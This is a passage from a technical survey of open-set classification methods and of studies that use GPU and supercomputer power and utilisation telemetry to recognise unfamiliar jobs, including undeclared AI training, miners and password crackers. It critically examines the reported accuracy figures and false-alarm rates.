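The first part is small if the example is much closer to its own anchor than to any other. It can be small even when the example is far from every anchor, so the second part penalises the distance between the example and its own anchor. Miller and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. After training, they move each anchor to the average position of the examples from its class that the network labels correctly.

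To decide whether to reject an input, the classifier computes $\gamma_j = d_j(1 - s_j)$ for each class $j$, where $d_j$ is the input's distance from class $j$ and $s_j = e^{-d_j}/\sum_k e^{-d_k}$ is close to 1 if class $j$ is clearly the nearest. It rejects the input if the smallest $\gamma_j$ is above a threshold.

This score can be low even when an input is far from every anchor. In a three-class network, an input with raw scores of (100, 0, 0) is 90 away from the first anchor and more than 100 away from each of the other two. That gap of more than 10 makes $s_1$ almost exactly 1, so the rejection score is only about 0.005. A fairly ordinary known input with raw scores of (7, 2, 0) gets about 0.004, so it would be difficult to reject the first input and keep the second. Using the distance alone avoids this problem. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues do this in their version of the method for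 jobs on the Summit supercomputer (*Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*).

Like OpenMax, class anchor clustering relies on unknown inputs landing outside the clusters. Tighter clusters make this more likely, but the loss involves only known classes, so training does not explicitly move unknown inputs away from them. The main difficulty is still unknown inputs that resemble the known classes. Miller and colleagues trained a network on images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles and set the threshold so that it accepted only 1% of unknown images. The network then accepted and correctly classified 68% of the known images when the unknowns were house-number digits, but only 33% when they were other everyday things.

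### Fitting to known jobs alone

One-class methods treat all known jobs as a single class, whatever their names. Kimpson's monitor from the first section, which he fitted only to declared work, is one example.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary with most of the known jobs on one side and rejects anything on the other, assuming that unknown jobs fall there. Scheirer and colleagues point out that with a flat boundary, the accepted side extends to infinity. A curved boundary can enclose the known jobs, but somebody has to decide how tightly, usually without examples of the jobs it should reject.

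An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An operator can fit one to known jobs and reject any job it reconstructs badly, assuming that it will reconstruct anything new badly. This assumption probably fails for simple signals, such as the flat power trace of an idle GPU, which are easy to reconstruct even if the fitting data included nothing like them. Miller and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found reconstruction error alone unsuitable for recognising new classes.

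Density methods estimate how common each combination of readings is among known jobs, written $p(x)$, and reject the rare ones. They assume that a job with rare readings is probably unknown. Li and colleagues object that rarity is the wrong criterion. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a job is unknown depends on $p(x \mid \text{unknown})/p(x)$, and data on known jobs contain no information about the numerator. Switching from watts to the logarithm of watts also changes which jobs count as rare, but it leaves this ratio unchanged.

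They illustrate the problem with a single reading that follows a bell curve around 0 for known inputs and around 2 for unknown ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the known data treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC is about 85.5%. A rule that treats higher readings as more suspicious gets 92.1%, even though it describes the known data very badly. If new jobs always drew more power than old ones, a crude power limit would beat a perfect density model, but an operator would have to know in advance that the new jobs drew more power.

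The same thing happens with real data. As Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model fit its ImageNet data less well, the model became steadily better at detecting unseen classes.

### Adding a background class

One can also show the classifier examples of other things during fitting. The direct way is to add a class called "other", which would be the 27th for the MIT networks. Another way, outlier exposure, keeps the original classes but fits the network to spread its probability evenly over them whenever the input is an outlier:

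$$L = \ell(\text{known example}, \text{its label}) + \alpha\,\ell(\text{outlier}, \text{equal probabilities})$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. Both methods assume that future unknowns will resemble the outliers in the fitting data.

Li and colleagues tested the extra class with a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put unseen bottles and cans in "other", but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

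In their tests, outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of unseen image, but not of handwritten digits, probably because these look so different from ordinary photographs. It also reduced the network's accuracy on altered versions of the known images by more than 10%. Training a network to avoid confident answers on a wide range of unfamiliar inputs can evidently make it less accurate on familiar inputs that have been slightly changed.

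Collecting examples of non-training work is easier than collecting examples of every object that isn't a porcupine. Inference, physics simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining probably cover much of what people do with large numbers of GPUs besides training, and a verifier can run all of these on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari's data on inference and other non-training work are a background class of this kind.

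### Does a better classifier also reject better?

The high scores on the MIT data would be encouraging for open-world monitoring if a classifier that names known networks well were automatically good at rejecting unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues make the best case for such a link, using image classifiers. On small standard benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Across a range of classifiers on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99.

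They suggest that more accurate networks tend to be better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give match how often they are right. A low probability is then a better sign that the network's answer is wrong.

They also showed that simple rules work much better when the classifier is trained better, such as for longer and on more varied versions of the images. The table gives AUROC on three of the standard benchmarks, with the first three rows from Miller and colleagues and the last two from Vaze and colleagues. The known classes in these benchmarks are chosen at random, so small differences mean little.

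| Method | House-number digits (6 known, 4 unknown) | CIFAR10 objects (6 known, 4 unknown) | TinyImageNet (20 known, 180 unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 88.6% | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| OpenMax | 89.4% | 69.5% | 57.6% |
| Class anchor clustering | 94.1% | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Softmax threshold, better fitting | 96.0% | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| Raw-score threshold, better fitting | 97.1% | 93.6% | 83.0% |

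With better fitting, even the plain softmax threshold beat class anchor clustering on all three. Most of the improvement came from the fitting rather than from switching to raw scores.

Measuring distance from the known classes can fail to detect an unseen one. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance from those classes inside the network, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two were nearly the same.

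To measure how much information is lost in this way, they fitted a separate classifier to the network's internal descriptions of both known and unknown images. Even with the unknown images to learn from, which no real detector would have, this classifier couldn't completely separate the two groups. For the largest network tested, which had learned from internet-scale data, its AUROC on unknown images similar to the known ones was still more than 5 points short of 100%. No rule that uses the network's internal descriptions could close that gap.

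The two findings are compatible. Vaze and colleagues compare networks on the same task and find that the more accurate ones tend to reject better. But a highly accurate network does not necessarily reject well. Their own network for identifying car models was 97.1% accurate, and its AUROC was 94.0% for dissimilar unseen cars but only 82.2% for similar ones. The number of known classes probably matters too, because a network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object must learn many more features than one that distinguishes three. Li and colleagues accept that fitting on many classes generally helps.

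*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends the group's 2022 paper, examines when more data on known classes is enough to bring a detector of unknowns close to the best possible performance. In ordinary classification, more data can be enough whatever the data look like. Fang and colleagues prove that no method of detecting unknowns can achieve this for every possible combination of known and unknown data. One reason is that known and unknown data can overlap, but some of the impossibility results hold even without overlap.

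They also find conditions under which detection is learnable. For standard neural networks with no overlap, the condition is that the number of possible inputs is finite. Telemetry technically satisfies this because sensors report rounded numbers. But a one-minute record on the MIT system has 3,780 readings, so the number of possible records is enormous and the result has little practical use.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They show that detection is learnable if every unknown input is more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from every known one. In that case, their general procedure accepts a job only if it is within $\tau$ of some job in the fitting data. It never accepts an unknown job, and it rejects fewer known jobs as the fitting data grow. They also prove that without such a gap, a lack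 of overlap between known and unknown inputs isn't enough, however much data one collects. They suggest that practical methods may do well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties such as this gap.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't refute the correlation Vaze and colleagues measured. They mean that good results on one set of unknowns can't guarantee good results on the next, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. Recent methods such as *GHOST* still improve standard scores like AUROC and FPR95, but no method can be designed to avoid this limit.

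In the Summit data, which are time series, closed-set accuracy seems to be a poor guide to how well a classifier rejects unknown classes. Karimi and colleagues tested their classifiers on jobs from the three months after the fitting period. Accuracy on known classes was only 49–66%, but the system still rejected 82–90% of jobs from unknown classes. Changes in the workload might explain this, because jobs that drift away from the old clusters become harder to classify correctly but easier to reject.

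### What carries over to telemetry

The MIT scores of 93–95% are weak evidence that those classifiers could reject unfamiliar jobs. Leakage probably inflates the scores, and the 26 classes come from only ten families of network, which makes the task closer to the small image benchmarks than to ImageNet. The 28 summary numbers also don't capture rhythm, so no rejection rule that uses only these numbers could separate two jobs that differ only in rhythm. A verifier would therefore want to keep some information, such as rhythm, that isn't needed to name known networks.

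Hardware and software changes are likely to cause more trouble with GPU telemetry than with photographs. The same network can produce quite different power and memory readings on a newer GPU or with a different batch size. A distance rule can't distinguish a new workload from a new chip, because either can put a job far from the centre. Operators would probably have to refit the rule for each GPU model and adjust the threshold after major software updates.

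Someone may also disguise an input to fool the classifier. Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to catch many images altered to pass as a very different class, but to miss those altered to pass as a similar one. An operator hiding training would presumably imitate the most similar permitted work. Prompt processing is an obvious candidate because its arithmetic intensity is close to that of training.

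The biggest difference is how the verifier wants unfamiliar jobs to be handled. Li and colleagues distinguish detecting that an input is new from handling it correctly even though it is new, and they show that methods for one can harm the other. A training detector has to handle new models correctly. Tight clusters around known networks would work against this, because a training run with an unusual architecture would fall outside all of them.

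The background-class approach therefore seems the most useful of these methods for training detection. The detector would have two broad classes, training and everything else, with as much variety as possible in both. It could still fail like the network that could recognize porcupines but not hamsters. If the fitting data for "everything else" are mostly simulations and idle chips, the detector will probably mistake a new kind of inference that resembles training for training.

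## How did supercomputer classifiers handle jobs they had not seen?

Supercomputer operators have tested rejection rules on telemetry, partly because they want to catch people who mine cryptocurrency or crack passwords on publicly funded machines. None of the tests below involved identifying AI training, and several used computers without GPUs, but they show how well rejection rules work on real jobs rather than photographs.

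### Eleven known programs and an "unknown" label

In *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) fitted a classifier to 11 benchmark programs that imitate common scientific software, such as equation solvers and molecular simulations. They ran the programs on Volta, a supercomputer with 52 machines at Sandia National Laboratories. Each machine logged 721 measurements of its memory, processors and network every second. They cut the first and last 40 seconds of each job and summarized each measurement over the remaining time with 11 statistics, such as its mean, spread and 95th percentile, giving up to 7,931 numbers per machine.

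Each program has its own random forest, which classifies a job as that program or something else. The forest's confidence is the share of its trees that classify the job as that program. If no forest reaches a confidence of 0.75, the job is labeled "unknown". Unlike softmax probabilities, these confidences don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low for the same job.

Ates and colleagues chose the threshold using two kinds of unfamiliar job. For the first kind, they left a whole program out of the fitting data, so the right answer was "unknown". For the second, they left out only one of a program's input settings, so the right answer was still the program's name. A high threshold helps with the first kind and hurts with the second, and 0.75 gave the best average. They seem to have used the same experiments to choose the threshold and to report the scores, so the scores may be slightly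 too high.

### What the Taxonomist scores count

The scores are F-scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is the best possible. The random forests scored 1.000 when the fitting data included all 11 programs and all their input settings. Ates and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic. It may also involve leakage, because they classify each machine separately and don't mention keeping machines from the same run together when splitting the data into fitting and test sets.

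The classifier also handled new input settings well when the threshold was 0.9 or lower. When a whole program was missing from the fitting data, the classifier usually labeled its jobs "unknown". It did worst on BT and SP, two solvers for partial differential equations that load the machine in similar ways. If one was missing, the classifier tended to mistake it for the other.

Ates and colleagues then tested jobs from outside the 11 programs. They ran several cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker in benchmark mode. They also used 58,366 jobs that 28 people had run on Volta over six months. "Unknown" counted as the right answer for every job in both sets, and the random forests' F-score was almost perfect.

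A classifier that always answered "unknown" would score perfectly on both sets. The table compares it with one that names every known program correctly but never answers "unknown".

| Test | Jobs in the test | Always "unknown" | Never "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs known | Known only | Fails | Passes |
| One program left out | Mostly known | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Miners and password cracker | Unknown only | Passes | Fails |
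| Six months of Volta jobs | Unknown only | Passes | Fails |

Taxonomist did well on all four with the same threshold, so it must have learned something about the 11 programs. The Volta jobs were probably easy to reject, though, because the benchmarks used three or four fixed inputs each and mostly ran on four machines, and most real software presumably looks quite different. The Volta jobs also had no labels, so if a user ran one of the 11 programs, the correct name would have counted as an error.

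Even a perfect score here would help little in finding miners, because a new climate model would also be labeled "unknown". An operator who investigated every job with that label would have had to check nearly all of the 58,366 jobs, or more than 300 a day.

### Real jobs instead of benchmarks

In *ARcode*, Li, Cook and Chen (2023) tried a similar approach on 23,665 production jobs from Cori, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The jobs came from 12 widely used scientific programs and ran for between one minute and 48 hours. Their random forest, modelled on Taxonomist, used statistics on only power, memory use and instructions per processor cycle. It correctly identified the program for 93.8% of the jobs when it had to choose one.

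Accuracy on known programs fell as the researchers raised the confidence threshold. At 0.8, the forest correctly named only 62% of the jobs running BerkeleyGW, a materials-science program. ARcode, the researchers' own method, turns the readings over time into an image and classifies it with a neural network. It was right about 84% of these jobs, although it was less accurate than the forest overall when neither could answer "unknown". Real jobs seem to vary enough that a threshold strict enough to reject unseen programs can also reject many known ones. The forest might have done better with all 721 of Taxonomist's readings.

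Li, Cook and Chen also left one program at a time out of the fitting data, but the test still contained all 12. A classifier that never labeled a job "unknown" would therefore get about eleven-twelfths of its usual score, or roughly 86% for the random forest, while missing every unfamiliar job. Measuring how well a classifier rejects unfamiliar jobs requires scoring them separately from known jobs.

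Operators want telemetry because they can't enforce a list of approved programs by reading program names. About 42% of the names that Cori's job records took from users' scripts were wrong or useless, such as "test" or "b.sh".

### Summit: 119 classes from 200,000 jobs

Karimi and colleagues had no program names to learn from, so they grouped jobs on the Summit supercomputer by the shape of their power use over time. For each job, they averaged the power draw across its machines every ten seconds and computed 186 features, such as the number of swings of a given size. They used a neural network to compress these features into ten numbers, then a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of similar jobs.

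Karimi and colleagues put about 200,000 jobs from 2021 through this process, and about 60,000 of them ended up in 119 usable classes. The other 70% or so were in clusters of fewer than 50 jobs, in clusters with mixed patterns, or presumably in no cluster at all. They left these jobs out of the data used to fit and test the classifier. The unknown jobs in their tests came from the same 119 classes, some of which they withheld each time. An operator would have to deal with the excluded jobs too.

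The closed-set classifier was 93% accurate with 17 known classes and 86% accurate with all 119. The open-set version's accuracy on the withheld classes fell from 93% with 17 known classes to 87% with 111. Karimi and colleagues suggest that more known classes fill more of the space, which leaves less room between them for a threshold. The closed-set figures are a bit easier to achieve than they look, because the clustering algorithm defined the classes using the same ten numbers the classifier receives.

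These classes also do not closely match "training" and "not training". Most machine-learning jobs on Summit were in the high-power, compute-intensive group, but so were most aerodynamics jobs. A classifier could therefore put every job in the right power class without distinguishing neural networks from airflow simulations.

### What happened in later months

For a more realistic test, Karimi and colleagues trained the classifiers on some months of data and tested them on the months that followed. Where the data allowed, they repeated this with different starting months and averaged the results.

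| Months of fitting data | Known classes | Known jobs named correctly, next month | Known jobs named correctly, next three months | Unknown jobs rejected, next month | Unknown jobs rejected, next three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 71% | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 80 | 81% | 66% | 86% | 85% |
| 6 | 96 | 82% | 64% | 89% | 89% |
| 9 | 96 | 92% | 49% | 84% | 82% |
| 11 | 118 | 58% | – | 85% | – |

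Both models were fitted on nine months of data and tested on the next three. The closed-set model scored 49% on jobs from the 96 known classes, and the open-set model scored 82% on jobs from other classes. Because the two scores cover different jobs, they don't show that the open-set model coped better with change.

Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, the share of jobs from known classes that the open-set model wrongly rejected. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 jobs belong to known classes and 100 to new ones, and the model rejects 82 of the new jobs. If it also rejects 50 known jobs, 62% of its rejections are correct. If the known jobs have drifted so far that it rejects 450 of them, only 15% are correct. The model scores 82% in both cases, and a model that rejected every job would score 100%.

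The 49% is the worst of the three-month results, and the others are around 65%. It comes from a single period, because with one year of data, a nine-month fit leaves only October to December for a three-month test. The jobs people ran seem to have changed late in the year. The number of known classes rose from 96 to 118 between the nine-month and eleven-month fits, and the model fitted on eleven months of data named only 58% of December's known jobs correctly. More fitting data evidently didn't keep the classifier accurate when the jobs changed.

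### Choosing Summit's threshold

The open-set model uses class anchor clustering with a plain distance rule. It accepts a job as known if the distance to the nearest class centre is within a threshold. Karimi and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, treating the classes missing from the fitting months as unknown. Accuracy rose and then fell as they loosened the threshold. This accuracy must include known jobs, because accuracy on unknown jobs alone would be highest at a threshold of zero, where the model rejects every job.

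They describe no other way of setting the threshold, so they probably used the peak. If so, they chose the threshold using the same unknown classes they then tested it on. An operator couldn't set a threshold this way using jobs that don't exist yet. The best substitute is probably to leave out some known classes, as Ates and colleagues did, and hope that future ones will be about as different.

To keep up with new workloads, Karimi and colleagues propose clustering the rejected jobs again every three or four months. If a large group appears, an expert looks at its power traces and decides whether to make it a new class, and then the operator refits both classifiers. This seems fine for managing energy use, but it would be slow for a verifier because a training run could finish before anyone looked at its cluster. The expert would also still have to find out what the jobs were.

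### Learning only the approved work

Another approach is to learn what users are allowed to run and flag everything else. Kimpson's monitor, described in the first section, did this for a single GPU. Copos and Peisert had earlier proposed a version for a whole supercomputer rack in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), based on work from 2015 to 2017. They did so partly because the authorities had caught a researcher mining cryptocurrency on a US government-funded supercomputer in 2014.

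Copos and Peisert measured current 120 times a second with a single sensor on the power supply of a 36-machine rack. They ran 12 benchmark programs 50 times each, dropped the ones that finished too quickly, and fitted a random forest to groups of four two-second windows. To imitate a busy rack, they added together recordings of different programs.

The headline result is a precision of up to 97% and a recall of 95% for particular programs, even with others running. Results varied widely between programs. With nothing else running, the forest identified three large programs perfectly, but it found only 3% of the windows from CG, a solver with a fairly featureless trace. Only 17% of the windows it labelled as IS, a sorting benchmark, came from that program. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues later repeated the approach on an IBM server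 and got F-scores of 98% and 85% for two versions of a benchmark suite.

Both experiments used only programs that were in the classifier's fitting data. Copos and Peisert suggest raising an alarm when a job matches none of the approved programs, but they didn't test this on a miner or any other unlisted program. They acknowledge that their method can identify only the programs it was fitted on, so without a rejection rule it might well label a miner as IS.

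### Illicit work on GPUs

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Clemson University included illicit programs and worked with GPUs. *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2019) reported an accuracy of over 95% on four generations of GPU. A fuller version, *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2020), reported over 95% on three generations.

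The 2020 version used 83 authorised programs and 17 unauthorised ones, such as miners and password crackers. The classifier combined several LSTMs. Some processed regular samples of the GPU's power, utilisation and memory use, and others processed a log of when each computation or data transfer started and how long it took. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, which supplied the regular samples, lost about 30% of them on average, so Zou and colleagues interpolated the missing readings.

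PNNL trained its classifier on examples of both legitimate and illicit programs, so it is closer to the background-class method than to an approved list. *Safeguarding the Nation's Supercomputers* (PNNL, 2020) instead describes it as learning the patterns of legitimate science and flagging whatever looks strange for a human to examine. The illicit examples were a guess about what attackers might run, because PNNL had no data on real misuse. Its researchers collected suitable programs from public code-sharing sites.

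Even with that accuracy, the classifier could also have missed many illicit programs. If each of the 100 programs counted equally, labelling everything authorised would be 83% accurate. A classifier that was 95% accurate could miss five of the 17 illicit programs, or 29%, if all its mistakes were on illicit programs. The approach is still promising for known kinds of misuse, because miners and password crackers repeat the same few calculations for days. Neural-network training varies more and can look a lot like permitted AI work.

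### When is a list of declared jobs enough?

Copos and Peisert argue that a short list of known programs can cover most of the work at many scientific computing centres, because 10 to 50 programs make up 60–80% of it. That may be enough for a first filter, but even if the monitor recognised all of those programs perfectly, it would flag the remaining 20–40% of the work.

A declared list is more workable when the operator has promised to run only a few kinds of job, such as serving certain language models but not training any. The operator would declare each model and its serving software, and the verifier would record reference runs on the same type of GPU. Any undeclared job would then be a breach, as in the arrangement Kimpson has in mind. Alarms would still need to be rare enough for inspectors to investigate each one.

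Such a list would need regular maintenance. Copos and Peisert expect that compiling a program differently can change its power trace enough for the classifier to misidentify it, and a new version of a model or its serving software might do the same. If so, each update would require new reference runs to keep the monitor from flagging permitted work. *ShadowScope* (2025), which proposes a way to check GPU computations against approved behaviour, describes earlier checks of this kind as fragile, easily disturbed by other activity and hard to extend to many workloads.

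A list doesn't solve the BT and SP problem either. If undeclared training looks enough like declared inference, the monitor will accept it.

### Work since 2024

Some newer work on unknown supercomputer jobs examines the software itself instead of telemetry. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) compares program files by fuzzy hashes, short fingerprints that change only slightly when a file changes slightly. Its dataset has 5,333 files from 92 programs, and the test includes programs absent from the fitting data. In *SIREN* (2025), Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues collected such hashes and other details of running programs from volunteers on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, and used similarity between files to identify unknown software. This could help an operator who is allowed to inspect users' files, but it gives up the privacy that telemetry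 offers.

*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, November 2026) describes a small experiment that recorded 20 GPU readings from NVML ten times a second. It covered six conditions, including idling, a stand-in for a cryptocurrency miner, and "training" that consisted of repeated matrix multiplication with no neural network. The conditions separate clearly in the paper's plots, but the experiment did not include a test on an unseen workload.

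The miner's readings are odder. It supposedly ran the same multiplication as the "training", yet the GPU reported 0% utilisation and drew 87 watts instead of 349. An idle chip with its clocks kept high would look much the same, whereas Zou and colleagues describe real illicit programs as heavy users of the GPU. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether real miners can be caught.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Taxonomist or Summit tests on a large collection of GPU jobs. The most relevant recent experiments, by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp, instead test whether a detector can recognise training when the model or type of job is new to it.

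## How well do detectors recognise training jobs they have not seen?

In 2026, two teams fitted classifiers to labelled examples of training and other work, then tested them on jobs missing from the fitting data. Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's built-in counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe outside the chip. Both detectors recognised nearly all ordinary training, even of networks that were new to them, but they were worse at avoiding false alarms. Inference, especially prompt processing, looks like the hardest work to tell apart from training, and how often a detector flags it seems to depend heavily on the fitting data.

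### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 117 GPU-hours of work on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. They logged nine counters, covering GPU and memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer.

Of the 867 training runs, 446 were ordinary jobs, including small image and language networks, fine-tuning, and 152 runs that spread models of 7 to 70 billion weights across several GPUs. In the other 421, the researchers disguised the training. Language models account for 264 of the 352 inference runs, and the rest include image classification, speech recognition and image generation. The remaining 185 runs include 34 recorded on idle GPUs, which are presumably easy to tell from training.

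The main test cuts each run into overlapping 30-second windows and reduces each window to 166 numbers. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of each counter. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal resembles a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds. The rest describe other patterns, such as how quickly memory use grows and whether the power draw has a regular cycle. From these numbers, a random forest of 400 trees estimates the probability that the window comes from a training job.

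On runs that were not used to fit it, the forest was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other windows. The number of alarms in a real data centre would also depend on the base rate, which a later section covers. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up the 166 numbers with fixed weights, was only 89.8% accurate, so combinations of readings evidently matter.

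Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as results on undisguised jobs, but the test used 1,396 runs and their collection has only 983 undisguised ones. At least 413 of the runs must therefore have been disguised training, mostly of kinds the forest had been fitted on. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Given the detection and false-alarm rates, the accuracy implies that about 65% of the windows were training, while the published precision of 97.4% implies about 54%. Averaging over several rounds of testing might explain the gap, but it would be unwise to rely much on the second decimal of 3.06%.

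They also report that a forest fitted on all nine GPU models is 100% accurate on new runs of undisguised jobs. This is hard to reconcile with a 3% false-alarm rate, because the inference and non-AI jobs should be the same in both tests. Disguised training looks a lot like inference, so including it in the fitting data may make a forest more likely to flag inference as training. An experiment by Kimpson, described below, gives this explanation some support.

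### New runs, new workloads and new chips

The 98.2% result comes from new runs of familiar workloads. Rahman and Tajdari ran each workload almost nine times on average, so the fitting data usually included several other runs of the same workload as a test run. Keeping each run entirely in either the fitting data or the test data avoids the leakage that probably inflated the MIT scores, but it doesn't test the detector on unfamiliar workloads.

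In a stricter test, the researchers held out each undisguised workload in turn, fitted the forest to the others, and tested it on the one held out. Accuracy averaged 97.6%, only slightly lower than on familiar workloads. Of their results on ordinary jobs, this is the closest to an open-world test.

The average error of 2.4% combines missed training with false alarms, but it still limits how high either rate could be. There were about 90 workloads: 34 ordinary training, 40 inference and 16 or 19 of other kinds. If each counted equally, the error amounts to roughly two whole workloads. If all the errors were missed training, the detection rate on an unseen workload would average about 93%. If they were all false alarms, the false-alarm rate would average about 4%. The actual mix of errors is somewhere between these extremes, either of which would be a respectable result.

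The errors could still be a serious problem if they are concentrated in a few workloads. For example, the forest might always misclassify two workloads and classify the rest correctly. If one of them were a popular way of serving chatbots, a cloud provider would get constant false alarms.

Rahman and Tajdari report 19 non-AI workloads in their text but 16 in their summary table. Adding the 93 training workloads (34 ordinary and 59 disguised) and the 40 inference workloads gives 152 or 149, but they state a total of 162. Their appendix lists only the disguised jobs, so it doesn't show which count is correct. The 97.6% would mean much the same with either count. The larger concern is that fewer than 20 kinds of job have to represent everything else that people run on GPUs.

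An unseen workload can also closely resemble workloads in the fitting data. The inference runs include Qwen-2.5, a family of language models, in sizes from 3 to 72 billion weights. If each size counts as a separate workload, the forest is still fitted to the other sizes when one is left out. Leaving out a whole category, such as all image generation or all scientific computing, would be a harder test.

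Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine GPU models in turn and fitted on the other eight. Accuracy on the omitted model was 100% for every GPU except the B200, where it was 99.8% in their table and 99.4% in their text. Fitting and testing on a single GPU model gave lower scores, down to 95.1% on the laptop chip, probably because there was much less data to learn from.

This is encouraging, since a new chip could easily mislead a detector that relies on power and memory readings. But the forests needed varied fitting data. Those fitted on one consumer GPU and tested on a data-centre GPU were often less than 50% accurate, which is worse than guessing. The test also mostly used workloads that were already in the fitting data from other chips. After each hardware generation, a verifier will face new models on new chips, and Rahman and Tajdari did not report a test that left both out of the fitting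 data at once.

### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp covered a narrower range of jobs with a much faster instrument, the current probe from the first section. On one NVIDIA H200, they recorded each of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which updates only a small fraction of the weights), and gradient accumulation (which adds up gradients from several batches before each weight update).

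Each combination was recorded ten times for five seconds, and the model was reloaded every time so that traces of an earlier job couldn't help the classifier. This gave 510 training recordings and 170 inference recordings. Another 250 came from 25 workloads classed as non-AI.

To test the detector on unseen models, they divided the data into five parts by model family, fitted the detector on four and tested it on the fifth. It sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI with 97% accuracy and a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. Macro-averaged F1 is the F-score from the Taxonomist tests, calculated separately for each of the three classes and then averaged so that the largest class doesn't dominate the result. A classifier that labelled every recording as training would be 55% accurate here, but its macro-averaged F1 would be only about 0.24.

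Neither figure shows how often the detector raises false alarms. The unrounded accuracy, 96.6%, means about 32 mistakes in 930 recordings. If all 32 were inference recordings labelled as training, the macro-averaged F1 would be 0.955 and the false-alarm rate on inference would be 19%. The F1 would be the same if the detector had instead mistaken 16 training recordings and 16 non-AI recordings for inference, with no false alarms.

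It is also unclear whether the non-AI workloads in the test were new to the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp describe the split between training and test data only in terms of model families. If they treated each non-AI workload as its own family, the test included unseen ones. Otherwise, recordings of the same workload could be in both sets, and that part of the score would measure only how well the detector handles familiar workloads.

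Even a clean split would have been a limited test of non-AI work. Apart from an idle GPU, the 25 workloads are single operations repeated in a loop, such as multiplying matrices, sorting numbers or copying memory. A real simulation combines many operations and changes pace as it runs.

The unseen models were also fairly conventional. All 17 are language models, and 15 have a "dense" design, which uses every weight to process every token. They ran on the same chip with the same text length. The result is good evidence that the detector can recognise training of a new language model of about this size, but it doesn't cover image generators or models ten times larger.

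| Study | Left out of the fitting data | Still in the fitting data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Runs | Other runs of the same workloads | 98.2% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | One workload at a time | All other ordinary workloads, some of them similar | 97.6% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | One GPU model at a time | Mostly the same workloads on eight other GPU models | 99.8–100% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Families of language models | Other language models on the same GPU | 97% (three classes) |

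### First "is it AI?", then "is it training?"

Both teams use a separate random forest for each question, and the second forest classifies only the jobs that the first has labelled as AI.

Rahman and Tajdari chose this two-stage design partly because a single classifier with three classes can divide the probability that a job is AI between training and inference. For example, it might give a job a 35% probability of being training, 25% of being inference and 40% of being something else. It would then label the job as something else, despite a combined 60% probability that the job was AI. With two stages, the first would label the job as AI, and the second would then rate training as more likely than inference.

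In a two-stage detector, only the second stage is meant to screen out inference jobs, because the first passes on anything it recognises as AI. Suppose the first stage passes on 99% of AI jobs and 2% of non-AI jobs, and the second flags 98% of the training jobs and 4% of the inference jobs it receives. If the two stages' errors are unrelated, the detector catches about 97% of training jobs and wrongly flags almost 4% of inference jobs. It can flag at most 2% of non-AI jobs, because the first stage stops the rest.

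The two stages in Rahman and Tajdari's version also use different information. The first uses all 166 numbers, including the levels of power and memory use, which help to separate AI from other work. The second uses only the shape and timing of the readings, so it can't learn, for instance, that any job using 70 gigabytes of memory is training just because the fitting data included a training job that used that much. However, the 98.2% accuracy seems to come from a single forest that uses all 166 numbers, not from the two-stage version.

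### What training jobs have in common

A detector can recognise new models only if it relies on something that training jobs share. The most promising candidate is the weight update, in which the chip fetches weights and gradients from memory, does a little arithmetic on each, and writes the results back. Training any network requires this step, so a language model and an image network should both leave some trace of it.

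The probe cannot register steady current, so the update appears as a brief quiet spell in the fluctuations. Gargiulo and Kulp measure its depth as

$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\min_t \bar{e}_{20}(t)}{\text{median}(e)}$$

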